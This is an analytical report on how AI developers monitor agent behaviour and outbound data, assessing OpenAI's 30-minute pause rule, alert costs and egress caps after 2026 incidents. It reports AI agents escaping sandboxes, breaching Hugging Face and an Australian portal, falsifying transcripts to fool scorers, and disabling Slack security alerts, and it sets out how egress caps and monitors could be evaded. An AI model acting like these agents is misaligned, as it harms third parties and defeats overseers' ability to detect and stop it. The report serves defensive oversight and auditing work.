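The rule's main advantage is that the run pauses when staff are in doubt. At Target and Capita, as at OpenAI in June, activity continued unless someone decided to stop it. Under the rule, a tired analyst who puts off a decision no longer helps an intruder, provided that somebody enforces the time limit. The rule also addresses the problem of staff lacking the authority to act if the people who receive the page can stop the run themselves, which they can, according to OpenAI's technical report.

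The rule does much less to prevent confident mistakes. If it had applied to the port-sweep alert on 27 June, the responders might have traced the sweep to ExploitGym within 30 minutes and called the alert a false positive because they thought no attack was under way. Others might have called it a true positive, because an agent really had swept the network, and paused the run. OpenAI does not say which meaning of "false positive" it intends. A safer version of the rule would require staff to show that the agent had stayed within its permitted limits, which the responders could not have shown on 27 June.

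OpenAI is also writing rules about what staff must escalate, who must respond and who may approve a restart. Its list of triggers includes unauthorised communication between agents, which would have covered what the team saw in May even if no tool had raised an alert. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. This addresses the weakness in May more directly than better detectors would, although people have to recognise a problem before they can report it.

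### What the monitoring costs

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, a newer and more capable model, OpenAI requires it for all tool use.

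The Next Web points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. The overhead would be 10% of the total if OpenAI monitored half of its inference, and 2% if it monitored a tenth. OpenAI's overhead figure is an average, and the company says the overhead varies a lot between workloads. The figure also excludes the time staff spend answering pages and the time lost when they pause runs over false alarms.

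OpenAI's August publications don't give the number of alerts either, which would be more useful than the computing cost for judging whether staff can keep up. An invented example shows why the later stages are necessary. If the monitored agents produced 10 billion tokens a day and the detectors wrongly flagged one token in 10 million, the automated investigators would receive about 1,000 false flags a day. People would need 250 hours to check these at 15 minutes each. If the investigators correctly dismissed 99% of them, people would have ten left to check, which would take two and a half hours.

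The automated investigators would then make nearly all the decisions to dismiss a flag. Tsegai and colleagues found that such investigators can miss many attacks. OpenAI's system may be much better, since it uses stronger models and can read an agent's reasoning, but OpenAI's August publications don't include the rate of wrongly dismissed flags, which would show whether it is.

### Replaying the July attack

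OpenAI's best evidence for the new monitoring comes from running it on records of the July attack. In August OpenAI said that the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Business Today's later article, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

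It is unclear which escape this refers to. Agents reached the internet early on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. "Over 30 hours" better fits a later escape, which the technical report dates to the night of 9 July. The monitor may not have flagged the earlier access, or OpenAI may not have counted it as an escape.

The result is plausible because the agents made little effort to hide their intentions from anyone reading their reasoning. One agent considering the attack on Hugging Face reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized." There was also so much activity that even a monitor that missed most individual agents could have caught some of them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

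The replay is still weak evidence that the system would catch the next incident. While reviewing past activity, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. It does not say whether the deployed version includes those improvements. If it does, the replay tested the system on behaviour it had already been improved to find. A rule that flagged any agent using the word "swarm" would also have caught the July attack, because some of the agents called themselves a swarm, but it would miss an agent that never used the word.

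A successful replay also means little without a count of false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught the attack too, but staff would soon have stopped trusting its alerts or spent their days pausing harmless runs.

A replay also cannot test how staff would have responded to the alert. The port-sweep alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, much more warning than 30 hours, and the run still continued. The new pause rule makes a repeat less likely, but only a live alert or an unannounced drill can test whether people follow it.

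The records might also be unreliable. Some agents tried to alter the transcripts of their own actions to fool the test's automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found successful but small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the reviewers worked from a different record, but a monitor that depends on transcripts needs an independent log to check them against.

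A more convincing test would use incidents that the engineers had not seen when they adjusted the monitor, mixed in with many harmless runs. OpenAI could then report how many incidents the monitor missed and how many harmless runs it flagged.

### A live test in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Business Today, this let the team investigate while the run was still under way. The incident is better evidence than the replay because the monitor was working on a new event.

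*OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the alert was of the highest priority and staff could not show it was false, they should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot. In that case, the run stopped about an hour and three-quarters too late. The published accounts do not give the alert's priority, so staff may not have broken the rule, but OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening.

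A faster monitor would have made little difference here, because most of the delay came after a person had started reading the alert, as it did at OpenAI on 19 July. If the monitor had flagged the activity after one minute instead of 15, the run might have ended 14 minutes sooner.

OpenAI then looked for and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route. The monitoring had not flagged all of them at the expected severity. This matters under the new rule because an alert that the software rates too low does not start the 30-minute clock. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI's process misinterpreted some alerts. When an agent had failed to get the information it was looking for, the process treated this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside service, even though its requests had gone out. The models that Tsegai and colleagues tested misread empty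 search results in a similar way.

OpenAI found other incidents only through later searches. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for data on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that got around security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and expects the review to take months. These discoveries make the September case look less typical, because a count of incidents the monitor caught promptly leaves out those nobody has found yet.

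Developers other than OpenAI have also had models attack real systems during hacking tests. SecurityWeek reports similar incidents at Anthropic, which disclosed its cases on 30 July, and at Meta, all tied to testing by the security firm Irregular. A developer and an outside testing firm need to agree in advance who watches for alerts and who can stop the model. Otherwise, the people who notice a problem may lack the authority to act on it, like the outsourced analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed.

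A monitor also has to keep working while agents with access to a company's systems are active. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). OpenAI's August plan already included regular automated probes to check whether its controls were working. These probes could reveal a disabled alert if they included test events like those that would have exposed Equifax's blind monitor.

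## How many false alarms egress monitoring at an AI developer can bear

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 tracks its models' reasoning and actions. But an intruder could steal model weights without involving a model, for example by logging in with a stolen employee password and copying the files. Developers therefore also need to monitor the data that leaves their networks. How many false alarms they can tolerate from this egress monitoring depends on how many alerts their staff can check in a day and how long a thief needs to copy the weights.

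### Published egress controls

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, according to a summary in *Agentic AI Threat Classes* (2026). It also named insider-threat programmes as a required control for leading developers. Egress monitoring helps only against attacks that send the weights out over a network the developer monitors.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) described limits on how fast data could leave the computing environments that held the company's model weights. Anthropic introduced these egress bandwidth controls with Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 new security measures. The limits should slow a theft enough for security systems to detect the unusual traffic and block it.

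Anthropic called the egress controls preliminary and experimental, and promised in its announcement to keep improving them. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, so they were evidently not that low yet. The company was still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls and ways around them. It had designed the safeguards to stop groups such as criminals and corporate spies, but not states that target it specifically or insiders who can get access to the weights.

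After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a stricter design for its research computers, parts of which it was still putting in place. The computers may connect only to approved destinations. High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of internet content. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and OpenAI intends to prevent compromised programs from changing them. Approved connections still pass through tools that look for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of data.

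On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended similar measures in ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to let agents connect only to approved destinations, through a monitored gateway. The agencies are particularly concerned about the copying of model weights.

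The practices are meant to control disobedient agents, not to stop thieves. If an outsider tricks an agent into stealing weights, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so it falls outside their definition of a control incident. A monitored gateway would still help against a human thief whose traffic passed through it.

None of these accounts gives a false-positive rate for egress alerts. Anthropic discusses false positives, but for the software that screens conversations with its models. Without real figures, this section has to use an invented example.

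### A worked example

Suppose a developer's network makes ten million outbound connections a day and analysts spend 15 minutes on each alert. Suppose also that someone tries to steal the model weights once in five years and sets off one alert.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Analyst-hours a day | Analysts needed on duty at all times | False alerts for each theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
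| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 11 | about 1.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 25 | 2 | about 180,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | about 18,000 |

At £40 an hour, checking 1,000 alerts a day costs £3.65 million a year, or about £18 million for each theft. A large AI developer could afford this, and the spending would be worthwhile if a theft would cost more than £18 million and the analysts were certain to recognise the one real alert.

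A team probably couldn't review 1.8 million alerts over five years reliably if only one of them were real. An analyst who checks 32 alerts a shift and works 220 shifts a year gets through about 7,000 a year, so the team would need about 52 people, only one of whom would see the real alert. In some experiments, people missed most of the rarest items, even though those items were far more common than one in 1.8 million.

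With ten alerts a day, the developer needs an analyst on duty mainly so that someone is awake when an alert arrives. Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes about five people, who would spend only a tenth of their time on these alerts. A short queue also makes planted tests practical. One test a day would make up 9% of the alerts, while the longer queue would need 100 tests a day to reach the same share.

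The developer can also work backward from its staffing to the false-positive rate it can handle. One analyst who is always on duty can check at most 96 alerts a day. In the simple queue described earlier, 48 alerts a day would keep that analyst busy half the time. The average wait would be 15 minutes, and about 7% of alerts would wait more than an hour. For ten million connections to produce only 48 false alerts, the false-positive rate must be about 1 in 208,000.

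### Fewer connections to judge

A rate of 1 in 208,000 is about twice as strict as the target that the anomaly detectors in Axelsson's review missed. Newer detectors may do better, but a developer may find it easier to reduce the number of connections the detector checks.

A list of approved destinations reduces the number of connections the detector has to judge. Suppose the gateway refuses every connection to an address that isn't on the list, and lets through, without further checks, connections to services that only supply data, such as a software package repository. If these two rules settle 99% of the ten million daily connections, 100,000 remain. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would produce ten false alerts a day. To produce as few while checking all ten million, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in a million.

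The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the remaining connections carry data out and are the most likely to look suspicious. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, analysts get 100 false alerts a day. The developer also has to be right about what each approved service can do. OpenAI now inspects approved connections too, which makes sense after its agents reached the internet through an approved package service.

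Adding up traffic by destination reduces the workload further. If a developer has 200 approved destinations, software can compare each one's daily total with its usual level, which means checking 200 totals instead of millions of connections. A false-positive rate of 1%, unworkable for individual connections, then produces two false alerts a day. Daily totals can also expose a thief who splits a file among thousands of small transfers. They work badly for destinations that normally receive a lot of data, since an extra 100 gigabytes stands out at an address that usually gets one gigabyte but hardly at a backup store that gets five terabytes.

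A developer can also reduce false alerts by limiting who can open the weights. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. Software could compare every access with these approvals and raise an alert only when an approval is missing. This would miss a thief who had obtained approval, but analysts would not have to judge whether each legitimate access looked normal.

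Some alarms do not depend on traffic. *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*, by the chip company NVIDIA, recommends canaries, which are items planted to set off an alert when an intruder touches or uses them. A decoy file labelled as model weights, for instance, has no legitimate users, so nearly every attempt to open it deserves attention. The developer's own backup and scanning programs might still cause false alarms, and a thief who knew where the real files were would avoid the decoy.

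### How much time a cap gives responders

Whether an alert can safely wait an hour depends on the speed of the connection. The table shows how long it takes to copy a one-terabyte model, and the same model compressed to a quarter of its size. A thief could compress it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality.

| Maximum speed | One terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes |
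|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 56 hours |

At 10 megabits per second, a delay as long as Capita's 58 hours would let a thief take 261 gigabytes, about a quarter of the full file. A random quarter of the weights is of little use, but the same 58 hours would be just enough to take the whole compressed version. The developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would be worth stealing.

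A low cap also lets the staff handle more false alarms. With 56 hours available, the single analyst in the example could be busy 95% of the time instead of half, which allows 91 alerts a day, or a false-positive rate of about 1 in 110,000. Alerts would wait almost five hours on average, but fewer than 1% would wait longer than a day. The analyst can't keep up with more than 96 alerts a day, so above that number no cap gives enough time.

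All this assumes that an alert goes out soon after the copying begins. OpenAI's agents had unintended internet access for 11.7 days in July before responders began stopping the test runs. They were looking for help with their test, not stealing weights, but a connection capped at 10 megabits per second could have carried 1.27 terabytes in that time. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. That would be long enough to copy the full model seven times at the capped speed, though the two delays are not directly comparable because a single message is much harder to notice than a terabyte of traffic.

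### What a cap does not cover

A cap has to apply to the total traffic leaving the protected environment. If it applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls 20 machines can copy a terabyte in about 11 hours instead of nine days. But a total of 10 megabits per second allows only 108 gigabytes a day, or about 11 kilobytes for each of ten million connections. A cap that low is realistic for a small environment that holds the weights, but hardly for the developer's whole network.

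The developer must also send its models' answers to customers. A billion answers a day, at two kilobytes each, would total two terabytes. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic could take a terabyte in 50 days. Hiding it would be difficult, since the thief would have to alter the answers or the software that sends them, but a cap on other traffic would not prevent it.

Some thefts may never cross the developer's gateway. An intruder with a valid login could try to copy the weights from the developer's cloud storage to another account at the same cloud company. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticizes the agencies' practices for listing the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network as places to monitor, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The criticism also applies to human thieves, though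 Mitiga, as a security vendor, has an interest in finding gaps.

Partner companies that run the model for their own customers may also store its weights. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security controls. Its listed examples include audit logs and access approval, but not bandwidth limits.

### The cost of pausing by default

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts about its models' behaviour, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A developer could apply the same rule to egress alerts. If it received ten urgent alerts a day and staff could not resolve 5% of them in that time, it would pause an activity every other day on average, or about 183 times a year. With one theft every five years, there would be about 900 pauses for each theft.

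The cost of a false alarm depends on what it stops. Delaying one file transfer by two hours usually costs very little. Stopping a training run on 10,000 chips for two hours would cost £40,000 if each chip costs £2 an hour, and 183 such pauses a year would cost £7.3 million. The total would be lower if the chips could do other work in the meantime, and higher if the run had to restart from an earlier saved state.

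In this example, checking the ten alerts costs £100 a day, or £36,500 a year, and the pauses cost 200 times as much. A second analyst on duty day and night would cost about £350,000 a year. Preventing nine of the 183 pauses would save enough to cover that.

Over five years the pauses would cost £36.5 million. If a theft would cost £1 billion, raising the chance of stopping it by about four percentage points would make the pauses worthwhile. They can raise that chance only when responders are still unsure after half an hour. If responders recognise the theft sooner, they should stop it anyway, and if they wrongly dismiss the alert, there is no pause.

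A pause mostly disrupts the research team whose work stops, but it protects the whole company and outsiders whom a stolen model could harm. A team that loses an afternoon every few weeks, and has never seen a theft, will understandably ask for an exception. It may also press the responders to clear the alert before the half hour runs out. Responders who want to avoid an argument could then call a doubtful alert false, and the rule would fail without anyone openly breaking it.

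A developer could reduce this pressure by charging pauses to a central budget instead of the research team's. It could also have a second person check some of the alerts that responders cleared shortly before the deadline.

Exceptions need similar care because, as the study of public detection rules found, they tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. An exception to a traffic cap can be especially damaging. If a developer caps traffic at 10 megabits per second but lets one backup program send a gigabit per second, a thief who can use that program could steal a terabyte in 2.2 hours instead of nine days.

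### Blocking traffic automatically

Speed is the strongest reason to let software block suspicious traffic. OpenAI's rule allows up to an hour before a pause, and in that time a thief could copy a terabyte over any connection faster than about 2.2 gigabits per second. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

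The agencies' October practices reflect this concern. National Law Review reports that they recommend automatically shutting down an affected agent's activity and pausing similar agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also call for shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or are tampered with. Such a policy would have been relevant at Equifax, where traffic kept flowing after the inspection device stopped inspecting it.

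The main objection to automatic blocking is that every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. At 1,000 false alerts a day, software would block 1,000 harmless connections, and staff would probably soon switch the function off, as Target's security team did with automatic deletion of malware. An intruder could also trigger blocks on purpose to disrupt the developer or to learn how much data can leave unnoticed. Each block should also alert a person, because a thief who fails on one route may try another.

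These objections are weaker when the block is narrow and easy to undo, like the Illinois research facility's blocks on outside addresses. For large transfers, a developer could have software slow the connection instead of cutting it. At one megabit per second, a thief would get 225 megabytes during a 30-minute review, compared with 2.25 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second. A legitimate backup would finish late, but it wouldn't fail unless it ran past its time limit.

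Automatically stopping a whole training run because of one unusual transfer is harder to justify, since blocking the transfer already keeps the data in. The case for stopping the run is stronger if an AI agent appears to be behind the transfer, because the agent could look for another way out. OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task. A false alarm would then disrupt less work, because staff could stop only the suspicious activity.

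### Figures to request from a developer

The agencies recommend that developers work with independent auditors to assess their monitoring and detection, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer has good reasons not to publish its caps and exceptions, which would help a thief plan, but it could show them to an assessor in confidence. An assessor should ask for:

- **Connections and alerts.** The assessor needs the number of outbound connections and egress alerts a day, with the developer's definition of each, since the tool may judge packets, connections or daily totals.
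- **Outcomes.** Over a year, how many alerts came from attacks, benign triggers and mistakes by the tool, and how many did nobody resolve?
- **Response times.** These should run from the start of a transfer to the moment someone stops it. The slowest 5% and the figures for nights and weekends matter more than the average.
- **Copying times.** The developer should give the maximum speed of every route out, including exceptions, and the size of the smallest version of each model worth stealing. From these the assessor can calculate how long a thief would need, which should be well above the slowest response times.
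- **Staged thefts.** Tests should include slow transfers, transfers to approved destinations and transfers split among many machines. The number of tests matters too, because 60 tests without a miss are still compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%.
- **Exceptions.** Each should have an owner, a reason, a speed limit, a start date and a date for review.
- **Pauses.** The assessor should see how many there were and how long they lasted. The developer should also report how often a second reviewer disagreed with a decision to clear an alert.
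- **Working monitors.** The developer should report how many hours each monitor was out of action and what share of test alerts reached a person. In one of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent stopped automatic alerts to the security team on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent justified this with an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages to OpenAI's team, according to a report by The Verge that The Vanguard USA relayed. A test that checked only whether the detector had noticed the activity could have missed this fault.
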